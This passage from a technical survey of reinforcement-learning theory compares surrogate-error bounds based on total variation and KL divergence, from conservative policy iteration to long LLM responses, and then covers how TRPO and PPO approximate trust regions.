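Both constants follow from the two steps above. The error is at most $\varepsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ times the summed absolute change in occupancy. That sum is twice the TV between the two occupancies, which gives the constant 2, and the occupancy inequality bounds this TV by $\gamma\bar D/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the average-TV bound. Replacing $\bar D$ with $D_{\max}$ and $\varepsilon_\pi$ with its upper bound, $2D_{\max}A_{\max}$, gives the maximum-TV bound and doubles the constant to 4.

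Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, tighten the average-TV bound further. The changes in occupancy sum to zero, so adding a constant to $\bar A(s)$ in every state leaves the error unchanged. Only the *range* of $\bar A$, its highest value minus its lowest, matters, and half the range can replace $\varepsilon_\pi$. Every version has the same factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, multiplied by the following terms:

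| Version | Constant | Advantage term | Drift term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture (simplified) | 2 | Largest average advantage of the *target* policy, $\varepsilon'$ | $\alpha^2$ |
| Maximum TV | 4 | Largest advantage of any single action, $A_{\max}$ | $D_{\max}^2$ |
| Average TV | 2 | Largest average advantage of the *new* policy, $\varepsilon_\pi$ | $\bar D$ |
| Average TV, range form | 1 | Range of the new policy's average advantage | $\bar D$ |

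The average-TV penalty is second-order in the drift because it multiplies the average TV by $\varepsilon_\pi$, which also shrinks with the drift. Combining terms from different rows can produce a false guarantee. In the stay-or-leave example, combining the constant 2 with $\varepsilon_\pi$ and a squared TV gives an upper bound of 0.995 on an error that is actually 8.39.

A substitution in the other direction, replacing $\varepsilon_\pi$ with $A_{\max}$ while keeping $\bar D$ unsquared, is valid but can make the bound useless. Achiam made this substitution to get a penalty that an optimizer could use before the new policy is known. In each state, the penalty is then $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times $\mathrm{TV}(s)\,A_{\max}$, while the surrogate gain is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(s)\,A_{\max}$. For any $\gamma$ above 1/2, the penalty exceeds every possible gain, so the best update leaves the policy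 unchanged.

### Average against maximum divergence

The average TV is more practical than the maximum because a developer can estimate it from sampled states, whereas no sample can establish a maximum over all states. The two can also differ greatly. If the new policy behaves completely differently in one state that takes up 0.1% of the reference policy's discounted time, and identically elsewhere, the maximum TV is 1 and the average is 0.001.

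Schulman and colleagues had already limited the average divergence across states in their practical algorithm. They used the average as a heuristic because limiting the divergence in every state would have required too many constraints. They could test the maximum version only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average version. The later average-TV bound provided a justification for the heuristic.

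The average-TV bound still contains a maximum, $\varepsilon_\pi$, taken over every state, including states that never appear in the reference data. In the 0.1% example, the change in performance depends on how bad the new behaviour is in that one state, and the data contain little information about it. Achiam's two options are to use a worst-case value, which may make steps too small, or a rough estimate, which may let performance fall.

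A worst-case value can come from the reward range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the action values in a state differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\varepsilon_\pi$ is at most $D_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and the error is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\bar D\,D_{\max}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, values lie between 0 and 100. If the TV is the same in every state, this limit on the error falls below 100 only when the TV is under 0.0071. So a guarantee based on the reward range alone is informative only for very small changes in behaviour.

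### Where the slack comes from

The two policies in the original stay-or-leave pair leave with probabilities 0.01 and 0.02 and behave identically in the dead state, so the average TV is 0.005 and the maximum is 0.01. To apply the mixture bound, we can treat the new policy as the reference mixed with about 1% of a policy that always leaves.

| | Error allowed |
|---|---|
| True error | 8.39 |
| Average TV, range form | 25.0 |
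| Average TV | 50.0 |
| Mixture | 50.3 |
| Average and maximum TV, reward range only | 99.5 |
| Maximum TV | 197 |
| Average KL divergence | 312 |
| Maximum KL divergence | about 6,100 |

The gap between 8.39 and 197 is the product of four factors:

- The occupancy inequality assumes that once the runs separate, they stay apart for good, which costs 100 discounted steps. In fact, a run that stays in A under the new policy makes only 33.56 discounted visits before it leaves as well. This factor of 2.98 raises the error from 8.39 to 25.0.
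- The average-TV bound allows for average advantages of both +0.5025 and −0.5025. Here they are −0.5025 in A and zero in the dead state. The factor is 2, giving 50.0.
- The maximum TV counts the difference in A at full weight, although the reference policy spends only half its discounted time there. The factor is 1.99, giving 99.5.
- The limit on $\bar A(s)$ assumes that probability moves from an action with advantage +49.75 to one with −49.75, a difference of 99.5. The actual difference between staying and leaving is 50.25. This last factor of 1.98 gives 197.

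With the surrogate at −25.25, the average-TV bound places the true change between −75.25 and +24.75, which does not even settle whether the new policy is better or worse. The range form gives −50.25 to −0.25, just enough to prove that the new policy is worse. (Metelli and colleagues state only the lower limit, but the same argument gives the upper one.)

A better proof could not remove the factor of 2.98 without more information. The policy that never leaves A has the same average TV from the reference, 0.005, and the same size of average advantage in A, 0.5025. Its error is 25.00, exactly what the range form allows, because it stays in A for 100 discounted steps. Any valid bound based only on those two numbers must cover both policies. Papers also call a bound "tight" in a much weaker sense. Achiam and colleagues mean only that both sides are zero when the two policies are identical.

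The KL rows are worse because of Pinsker's inequality. Achiam and colleagues replace $\bar D$ with $\sqrt{\tfrac12\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average KL divergence over the reference policy's states. In the example this is 0.031, six times the actual average TV. Schulman and colleagues use $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$, which is looser by another factor of 2, and apply it to the state with the largest divergence. The KL version in Metelli and colleagues is half what it should be, because they measure distance by the full summed absolute difference, which is twice the TV, but print Pinsker's inequality with the constant for TV.

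Achiam and colleagues also use the KL form to limit the damage from a single update. Suppose the optimizer maximizes the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$. Not moving is always an option and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the chosen policy's surrogate gain cannot be negative. The true value therefore falls by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

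With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the settings in Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments, this is 1,400 times $\varepsilon_\pi$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is vacuous unless $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below about 0.07. Performance still improved mostly steadily in those experiments, which is evidence that the method works but not that the bound explains why.

### How large a step each bound permits

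A looser bound slows training. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) proposed choosing each update to maximize a lower bound on the improvement, and stopping when no update has a positive lower bound. Metelli and colleagues extended the method in a paper with the same title. For a mixture, the lower bound is a gain proportional to $\alpha$ minus a penalty proportional to $\alpha^2$, so the best $\alpha$ has a simple formula.

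Applied to the move from the stay-or-leave reference towards the policy that never leaves, the bounds recommend very different steps:

| Bound used to choose the step | Best $\alpha$ | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, with $\varepsilon'$ from the reward range | 0.0000063 | 0.00008 | 0.00016 |
| Mixture (simplified), with the true $\varepsilon'$ | 0.0013 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
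| Average TV | 0.25 | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Average TV, range form | 0.51 | 6.4 | 17.0 |

The first row is Kakade and Langford's published step size. Their penalty counts every action drawn from the target as a disagreement with the reference, but the never-leave policy picks the same action as the reference 99% of the time. The average-TV bounds measure the actual difference, so they permit steps hundreds of times larger. Metelli and colleagues point out that this matters most near the end of training, when the greedy policy and the current one are nearly the same. They also note that the greedy target is no longer always the best choice, because a less ambitious target closer to the current policy can have a larger guaranteed gain.

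### When the advantages are estimates

Schulman and colleagues leave errors in the advantages out of their theory. Achiam puts them back. Let $\hat A$ be any estimate of the advantages, and let $c(s)$ be its largest error over the actions in state $s$. Replace $\bar A(s)$ in the surrogate with the average of $\hat A$ under the new policy minus its average under the reference. The limit on the error then grows by

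$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu}\big[c(s)\,\mathrm{TV}(s)\big].$$

This extra term is first-order in the drift, just like the gain, so a smaller step no longer guarantees an improvement. In the stay-or-leave example, suppose the estimated advantage of staying is 50.25 higher than that of leaving. A small move towards staying is guaranteed to be an improvement if neither estimate is off by more than about 25. With larger errors, leaving could be the better action, so no step size guarantees an improvement.

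The bound also depends on how the advantage is estimated. *Generalized advantage estimation* blends short-range and long-range estimates using a weight $\lambda$. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) restates the average-TV bound for this estimator, but for any $\lambda$ above zero the new penalty contains the number of states, which makes the bound hard to use when there are too many states to count.

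One remedy is to measure the target's average advantage with fresh runs instead of estimating it from a learned value function. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that the estimates then need to be accurate only in states the current policy visits, and that more runs can make them as accurate as necessary. If the errors are large, conservative policy iteration can still fail to improve the policy.

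Measuring the average advantage accurately can take many runs. Metelli and colleagues give a formula for the number needed to reach a chosen accuracy. In the stay-or-leave example, the never-leave policy has an average advantage of 0.2525 over the reference policy's states. Measuring this to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 6.6 million runs of 935 steps each, according to their formula. If the measured value is 0.2525, the method subtracts the possible error of 0.1 and takes a step of $\alpha = 0.039$, with a guaranteed gain of 0.29. The number of runs is a worst-case requirement, and a developer who knew more about the variability of the returns could use fewer.

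Noise also weakens safety guarantees. Achiam and colleagues apply the same bounds to *costs*, quantities such as damage to equipment that should stay below a limit, by treating the cost as a second reward and using the upper bound on its change. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) observes that this protection holds with unlimited samples, but in practice the method oscillates around the limit and often overshoots it. The paper attributes this to noisy estimates of the cost advantages and to the limit affecting the update only when the policy is already close to it.

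More data does not solve the problem if the value function cannot represent the true values. This is usual with *function approximation*, where a limited family of functions, such as neural networks of a fixed size, has to cover all states. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, argue that the guarantees of conservative and safe policy iteration assume accurate values for every state-action pair. Kakade and Langford assumed less, since their learner needs a small error only on average over the visited states, and fresh runs then check its proposal. The objection is strongest against algorithms that use the learned values without this check.

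Reliable policy iteration addresses this problem by using a value estimate that cannot exceed the true value. The estimate for each state-action pair may be at most the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows under the current policy. Repeatedly replacing the estimate with this upper limit can only raise it, and the process converges to the policy's true action values, so the original estimate cannot exceed them. Among the functions that satisfy the condition and are nowhere below the previous estimate, the algorithm picks the one furthest from that estimate. The estimates therefore never fall from one update to the next, although the true value of the policy may.

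Conservative reliable policy iteration adds mixture updates. Its lower bound on the gain is again quadratic in $\alpha$ and includes terms for the approximation error. The guaranteed gain is measured from the low estimate, not from the current policy's true value. If the true value is 49.75 and the estimate is 45, a guaranteed gain of 3 shows only that the new policy is worth at least 48, so it may be worse than the current one. The condition must also hold at every state-action pair, and checking it directly requires the transition probabilities.

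In the paper's initial simulations, the greedy version learned faster and ended with better policies than approximate forms of the older methods on an inventory-control task with frequent rewards. On a chain of states with sparse rewards, the conservative version learned slowly but often found a better final policy.

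## Bounds for language models that generate thousands of tokens

The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the discounted bounds is infinite for undiscounted text, where $\gamma = 1$. A discount makes the factor finite but also shrinks the reward, which usually comes entirely after the last token. For a response of 4,096 tokens, $\gamma = 0.99$ reduces the reward to about 10⁻¹⁸ of its original value. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the reward keeps two thirds of its value, but the factor is about 100 million.

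Bounds for text therefore use the number of tokens, $T$, in place of the $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted bounds. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives both kinds of bound, and in each the penalty grows with the square of the horizon. This growth is tolerable for a control task of 100 steps but not for a response of several thousand tokens.

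In this section $\mu$ is the rollout policy, and the reward $R(y)$ for a complete response $y$ lies between 0 and 1 unless the text gives another range.

### An exact identity for complete responses

Let $\rho_t = \pi(y_t \mid s_t)/\mu(y_t \mid s_t)$ be the two policies' probability ratio for token $t$, given the text $s_t$ before it. The ratio for the whole response is the product of the token ratios, so

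$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t - 1\Big)\Big].$$

This step requires $\mu$ to be able to produce every response that $\pi$ can produce. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stale but Stable* that common sampling methods can violate this condition by discarding unlikely tokens.

For two tokens, $\rho_1\rho_2 - 1 = (\rho_1 - 1)\rho_2 + (\rho_2 - 1)$. Repeating the same step for longer products gives

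$$\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T - 1 = (\rho_1 - 1)\,\rho_2\cdots\rho_T + (\rho_2 - 1)\,\rho_3\cdots\rho_T + \dots + (\rho_T - 1).$$

Qi and colleagues replace each product of later ratios with 1 and collect the difference in a remainder:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big]}_{L'_\mu(\pi)} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[R\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big]}_{\Delta}.$$

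The first term, $L'_\mu(\pi)$, is the previous section's surrogate objective in another form. Averaging $R$ over everything $\mu$ might generate after token $t$ gives that token's action value, and weighting by $\rho_t - 1$ gives the new policy's average advantage. The remainder $\Delta$ is therefore the surrogate's error with the opposite sign.

Suppose a response has two tokens and has a reward of 1 only if both are right, and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gets each token right with probability 0.5 and the new policy with probability 0.6, so the value rises from 0.25 to 0.36. In a correct response both ratios are 1.2. The surrogate is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.10, and the remainder is 0.25 × 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.01. Subtracting the remainder from the surrogate gives 0.11, the true gain. The surrogate includes the gain from improving each token separately but omits the extra gain from improving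 both.

A developer could avoid the remainder by keeping the full product, but a product of thousands of ratios usually makes the estimate very noisy. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies a compromise that keeps only the next few ratios after each token. If every ratio is within 0.2 of 1, each extra ratio can multiply a term by up to 1.2, so ten extra ratios can make it about six times larger and 100 can make it about 80 million times larger. The larger these terms can get, the more samples the developer needs to average them out.

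### Two bounds on the remainder

Let $\xi$ be the largest absolute reward. The term of $\Delta$ for token $t$ is then at most $\xi$ times the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ multiplied by $|1 - \prod_{j>t}\rho_j|$. Each factor has a simple meaning under the rollout policy:

- The average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ is twice the TV between the two next-token distributions, so it is at most $2D_{\max}$, where $D_{\max}$ is the largest token-level TV in any context.
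- The average of the other factor, for a fixed beginning of the response, is twice the TV between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. By the coupling argument this is at most $2(T-t)D_{\max}$.

Adding up $4\xi(T-t)D_{\max}^2$ over all tokens gives the first bound of Qi and colleagues:

$$|\Delta| \le 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

For the second bound, they use only the fact that the TV over the rest of the response cannot exceed 1. Writing $\bar D_t$ for the average TV at position $t$ over text from the rollout policy, they get

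$$|\Delta| \le 4\xi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar D_t.$$

Yang and colleagues stress that the second penalty is a sum over tokens, not an average. Even an average TV of 0.001 gives a penalty of 16.4 over 4,096 tokens.

Suppose that each token of a 4,096-token solution carries a risk of a fatal mistake, after which the reward is 0 and the two policies behave identically. The risk per token is 0.0002 under the reference policy and 0.0001 under the new policy, so the success rate rises from 44.1% to 66.4%, a gain of 0.223. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.181, so its error is 0.043. The quadratic bound on this error is 0.335, and the linear bound is 1.12. Neither bound can show that the new policy is better, because both are larger than the predicted gain.

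Subtracting 1/2 from every reward leaves the gap and the surrogate unchanged, because $\rho_t - 1$ averages to zero under $\mu$, and it lowers $\xi$ from 1 to 1/2. The quadratic bound's allowance then falls to 0.168, which is below 0.181, so the bound guarantees a gain of 0.013. For rewards between 0 and 1, the same shift halves all the surrogate-error bounds in this section. The published figures below do not include it.

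Even after the shift, the linear bound, which Qi and colleagues recommend for long responses because it has no $T^2$, can never guarantee an improvement, however small the update. If the TV in some context is 0.01, moving that probability can raise the expected reward by at most 0.01. The surrogate is therefore at most $\sum_t \bar D_t$, while the penalty is four times this sum, or twice the sum after the shift.

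### Tighter limits on the change in context

Li and colleagues derive several bounds from the other form of the error, in which each token contributes the new policy's average advantage multiplied by the change in the distribution of the preceding text. They bound token $t$'s contribution by $4D_{\max}$ times the TV between the two policies' distributions over the first $t-1$ tokens. Four of their five bounds differ mainly in how they limit this TV.

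Drift is also measured by $K_{\max}$, the largest token-level KL divergence in any context, and $K_{\text{seq}}$, the KL divergence between complete responses. Both take the average under the rollout policy, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF uses the reverse direction. $D_{\text{seq}}$ is the TV between complete responses.

The paper's example has $T = 4{,}096$ and $K_{\max} = 10^{-4}$, so Pinsker's inequality limits $D_{\max}$ to 0.0071. After 1,000 tokens, the bounds limit the change in context as follows:

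- The *classical* bound adds up the token-level limits, which gives $1{,}000 \times 0.0071 = 7.1$, although no TV can exceed 1.
- The *coupling* bound uses the same sum but stops at 1.
- The *Pinsker-marginal* bound first adds up the KL divergences, which gives at most 0.1 nats, and then applies Pinsker's inequality once. The result is 0.22. This limit grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so the full bound grows with $T^{3/2}$.
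- The *mixed* bound uses the distance between complete responses at every position, because the beginnings of two responses cannot differ more than the responses do. With $K_{\text{seq}} = 0.01$ the limit is 0.071.

The *adaptive* bound comes from the remainder $\Delta$ instead. It multiplies the measured average $\bar D_t$ at each position by a limit on how far the rest of the response can change:

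$$|\Delta| \le 4\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar D_t\,\min\Big(1,\;(T-t)D_{\max},\;\sqrt{\tfrac12(T-t)K_{\max}}\Big).$$

It is never looser than the coupling or Pinsker-marginal bound, and it is much tighter if the policy changes far less at most tokens than at the worst one.

The table gives two versions of the paper's results. The first uses only KL figures, converted with Pinsker's inequality. The second adds direct TV figures, $D_{\max} = 0.005$ and $D_{\text{seq}} = 0.05$. The last column gives the value of $K_{\max}$ below which the KL version guarantees an error of less than 1.

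| Bound | Formula | KL only | With TV | $K_{\max}$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | $2T(T-1)D_{\max}^2$ | 1,677 | 839 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Coupling | $4D_{\max}\sum_t\min(1,(t-1)D_{\max})$ | 113.8 | 79.9 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pinsker-marginal | $4D_{\max}\sum_t\sqrt{(t-1)K_{\max}/2}$ | 35.0 | 24.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Adaptive | as above | at most 35.0 | at most 24.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ or more |
| Mixed | $4T D_{\max} D_{\text{seq}}$ | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

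The bound of 4.1 is 409 times smaller than 1,677, but it still exceeds 1, the most any policy can gain or lose when the reward lies between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the resulting guarantee as non-vacuous. If the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.03, subtracting 4.1 guarantees only that the value will not fall by more than 4.07. Halving the bound with the shifted reward gives 2.05, which is also above 1.

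Part of the improvement comes from knowing $K_{\text{seq}}$, not from better proofs. The example assumes that $K_{\text{seq}}$ is 0.01, but it could be as large as 0.41 given $K_{\max}$ alone. At 0.41, the KL version of the mixed bound would be 52, which is worse than Pinsker-marginal. The last entry in the table assumes that $K_{\text{seq}}$ stays at 100 times $K_{\max}$, as in the example.

Drift in real training can far exceed these thresholds. When Yang and colleagues updated the generating model's weights only every eight training steps, their batch-average KL estimate spiked above 0.0028. The largest divergence in a batch cannot be below the average, so it was at least about 1,000 times the Pinsker-marginal threshold for 4,096 tokens.

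The KL versions are especially loose when the change affects only rare tokens. In the fatal-mistake example, $K_{\max}$ is 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the classical bound computed from it is 648. Using the true $D_{\max}$ of 0.0001 instead gives 0.335. A developer who has both models' full next-token probabilities should therefore compute TV directly.

### Comparing complete responses directly

There is a much simpler bound that uses no surrogate. For rewards between 0 and 1,

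$$|J(\pi) - J(\mu)| \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\mu(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where the distributions are over complete responses to the prompt $x$. The proof takes one step. The gap is the sum of $(\pi(y\mid x) - \mu(y\mid x))R(y)$ over responses. It is largest if every response that became more likely earns 1 and every other response earns 0, and the sum is then the TV.

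In both worked examples this bound is exact: the response TV equals the true gain, which is 0.11 for the two-token response and 0.223 for the 4,096-token solution. In the example of Li and colleagues, the response TV of 0.05 is an input to the mixed bound of 4.1, so a developer who can calculate the mixed bound already knows that the value cannot change by more than 0.05.

Even $K_{\max}$ alone gives a useful limit. If no token has a KL divergence above 10⁻⁴, the KL over 4,096 tokens is at most 0.41 nats, so the response TV is at most 0.45 by Pinsker's inequality. The classical surrogate bound is 1,677 for the same input. For a response of $T$ tokens, the TV limit is $\sqrt{TK_{\max}/2}$, which is below 1 when $K_{\max}$ is below $2/T$, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ for 4,096 tokens.

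The whole-response bound also makes the linear surrogate bound redundant. Qi and colleagues prove as a lemma that the response TV is at most $\sum_t\bar D_t$, so the value cannot fall by more than that sum. The linear bound is never tighter than this, even with the shifted reward.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give a similar bound using the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two distributions' probabilities. Their bound applies to any quality score between 0 and 1 and does not explicitly depend on length, but the distance itself can grow with length. They construct cases where no model of the available type matches the target exactly, and ordinary next-token training finds a model whose squared distance from the target grows in proportion to the number of tokens, although a much closer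 model exists.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) uses the squared Hellinger distance to show how quickly the loss falls with more data when learning from an expert who always gives the same response. The paper calls a TV version of this result trivial, but such a bound can still be the most informative one available for checking a single fine-tuned model.

A developer can also estimate the response TV from rollout data alone, since it equals

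$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\mu}\Big[\max\Big(0,\;1-\prod_t\rho_t\Big)\Big].$$

Each sample contributes a number between 0 and 1, so very large ratios cannot dominate the estimate. With 10,000 independently sampled prompts and one response to each, a standard concentration inequality puts the estimate within 0.014 of the true value with 95% confidence. Computing the estimate requires both policies' probabilities for the sampled tokens, but does not require finding a maximum over contexts.

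Surrogate bounds are better for very small updates because their error is second-order in the drift. If $TD_{\max}$ is 0.01, the response TV can be as large as 0.01, while the quadratic bound limits the surrogate's error to about 0.0002. The mixed bound limits the error to less than the response TV only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(4T)$, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for 4,096 tokens. If a developer knows only $K_{\max}$, the Pinsker-marginal bound is narrower than the bound on response TV only when $K_{\max}$ is below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. At that value, each bound already limits the quantity it covers to about 0.006.

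The whole-response bound can never prove an improvement, because it allows for a loss as large as the gain. It also counts harmless changes at full weight. If fine-tuning teaches a model to open every answer with a greeting that the old model never used, the response TV is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if every answer is as good as before. The surrogate bounds are also vacuous in that case, because the first token alone has a TV of 1.

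### Units between the token and the response

Token-level and whole-response analysis are the ends of a range. Suppose that the response consists of $m$ equal blocks, and treat each block as one action. Each block then has a KL divergence of at most $(T/m)K_{\max}$. Putting this into the classical bound, with $m$ steps instead of $T$, gives

$$m(m-1)\cdot\frac{T}{m}K_{\max} = (m-1)\,T K_{\max}.$$

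For the same 4,096 tokens and a $K_{\max}$ of 10⁻⁴, the bound is 1,677 when each token is treated separately, 6.1 when the tokens are grouped into 16 blocks, and 0.41 with two blocks. With one block the bound is zero, because the surrogate then equals the gap exactly.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents that alternate between writing text and receiving results from tools. Its improvement bound counts turns instead of tokens. After the same history, a tool's results have the same distribution under both policies, so they add no drift of their own. The first turn contributes no error because both policies start from the same prompts. According to the paper, its condition is sufficient but not necessary for improvement, so an update that fails it may still improve the policy.

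A surrogate that uses longer blocks needs the probability ratio of a whole block, which varies more than that of a single token. At the drift in this example, the extra variation may be modest. For small changes spread over common tokens, chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so the coverage coefficient for the whole response is at most about 1.0002⁴⁰⁹⁶, or 2.3. This makes 10,000 responses from the reference about as informative as 4,400 from the new policy, and a developer could estimate the gain with whole-response ratios, without a surrogate. This would not work if even a few rare tokens had large ratios, or if the drift were ten times greater.

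### Average divergence does not limit the maximum

All the token-level bounds above except the linear one depend on a maximum over all contexts. Li and colleagues show with a counterexample that an average cannot replace that maximum. Suppose the two policies have a KL divergence of 1 at one context, which the rollout policy reaches with probability $p$, and agree everywhere else. Then $K_{\max}$ is 1 for every value of $p$, while $K_{\text{seq}}$ equals $p$, which can be arbitrarily small.

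With $p$ = 0.0001, the classical bound allows an error of 16.8 million, but the value changes by at most 0.0001 because only one response in 10,000 reaches the context. The surrogate is exact, because an error requires the policies to differ at two points in the same response, which doesn't happen here. A small average difference between the policies can therefore limit the change in value even where the maximum difference is large.

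The surrogate's accuracy depends on the maximum drift, not just the average. Suppose the reference policy enters a rare context in 0.1% of responses and almost always answers correctly there, while the new policy enters it in 0.2% and almost always answers wrongly. All other responses are correct under both policies. The true loss is about 0.002, but the surrogate gives about 0.001 because it uses the reference's frequency for the context. Making both frequencies ten times smaller reduces the average drift tenfold, but the surrogate still underestimates the loss by half, so a limit on average drift cannot guarantee the second-order accuracy that makes small updates safe.

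Real models can have such isolated contexts. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and a rounding difference between the generation and training software can change which subnetworks are used. Li and colleagues give an example in which such a change lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001. One such context, which sampling may never reveal, raises $K_{\max}$ to at least 5.9 nats and makes the bounds that depend on it useless for long responses.

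### Why early tokens get more weight

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a limit on drift should depend on a token's position. Let $\ell_j$ be the largest TV allowed in any context at position $j$, and $\ell_{\max}$ the largest of these limits. Their version of the remainder bound is

$$|\Delta| \le 4\xi\sum_{t<T}\bar D_t\sum_{j>t}\ell_j \le 4\xi\,\ell_{\max}\sum_{t<T}(T-t)\,\bar D_t.$$

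The weight $T-t$ is the number of tokens after token $t$. In a response of 4,096 tokens, the first token has a weight of 4,095 and the last has a weight of 0, because no later text depends on it. The first half of the response accounts for three quarters of the total weight.

Their second idea is a *prefix budget*. Besides the limit on each token, the average TV over every beginning of the response must stay below a smaller value $b$. With the same token limit $\ell$ at every position, this changes the bound from $2\xi T(T-1)\ell^2$ to

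$$|\Delta| \le 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\ell\,b.$$

The weights decline along the response, so a given amount of drift does the most harm when it is concentrated at the start. The prefix budget prevents this, and the worst remaining case is an average TV of $b$ at every position. A budget on the average over the complete response would allow the concentration, and the corresponding bound is almost twice as large.

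These bounds are far too loose to be informative at the settings used in training. For one model, Mao and colleagues allow a TV of 0.15 at the first token, rising to 0.1875 at the last, with a prefix budget of 0.015 and up to about 8,000 tokens. Their bound on the error is then about 360,000, compared with 2.9 million for a uniform limit of 0.15 without the budget. An appendix gives a tighter version, which uses the fact that TV cannot exceed 1. With equal weights and a uniform limit of 0.15, this version is still about 480, although the reward cannot exceed 1.

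The mathematical case for stricter early limits is also weaker than it appears from the weights. The average $\bar D_t$ cannot exceed $\ell_t$, so the first inequality limits the remainder to $4\xi$ times the sum of $\ell_t\ell_j$ over all pairs of positions. Reversing the limits, so that early tokens have the loosest and late tokens the strictest, leaves this sum unchanged. The extra weight on early tokens appears only after the second inequality replaces every later limit with the largest one. An early change leads to new contexts, and a later change determines how much those contexts alter the surrogate's error, so reducing either helps. The better evidence for position-dependent limits comes from a training comparison by Mao and colleagues, in which limits that loosened along the response worked better than the same limits in random order.

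## Keeping each training update inside the bound

A *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to a reference policy, here the rollout policy, for a bound on the surrogate's error to hold. Most of the bounds for long responses assume that drift is limited in every context the model could reach. But each update uses only the contexts in its batch, and because all contexts share the same parameters, changing the policy in one context also changes it in the others. Practical methods therefore only approximate a trust region. They differ in how they measure drift and in what they do when it gets too large.

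### An explicit limit on KL divergence

Schulman and colleagues began with an algorithm that follows directly from their bound. Each update maximizes

$$M(\pi) = J(\mu) + L_\mu(\pi) - C\,K_{\max}, \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $K_{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. Leaving the policy unchanged gives $M = J(\mu)$, so the maximum cannot be lower than that, and the new policy's true value is at least $M$. With exact advantages, no update can make the policy worse. However, at $\gamma = 0.99$ the coefficient $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which makes the steps tiny.

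Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), their practical algorithm, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence over the sampled states:

1. Run the current policy and estimate the values of the actions it took.
2. Approximate the surrogate by a linear function of the parameters and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. Find the best direction with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids storing the full matrix of second derivatives.
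3. Move in that direction as far as the limit allows, and shorten the step if the actual KL divergence is too high or the surrogate has not improved.

In simulated robot experiments, policies trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. The natural gradient method, which differs mainly in using a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed limit, did not produce hopping or walking gaits that moved forward.

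In step 3, TRPO checks the new policy before accepting it, so the average-TV bound applies, up to sampling error. The bound is usually too loose to guarantee an improvement, however. Qi and colleagues note that TRPO is hard to scale to language models because it uses second derivatives.

### Clipping the probability ratio

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, needs only ordinary gradients. For a sampled token with probability ratio $\rho_t$ and estimated advantage $\hat A_t$, it maximizes

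$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the interval to its nearest end. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2. A token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common choice for reasoning models, uses the same clipping with group-mean advantages.

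Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further, but it does not prevent further movement. If the training software reproduces the rollout probabilities exactly, every ratio is 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping does not affect that step, however large it is. On later steps, gradients from other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further from 1.

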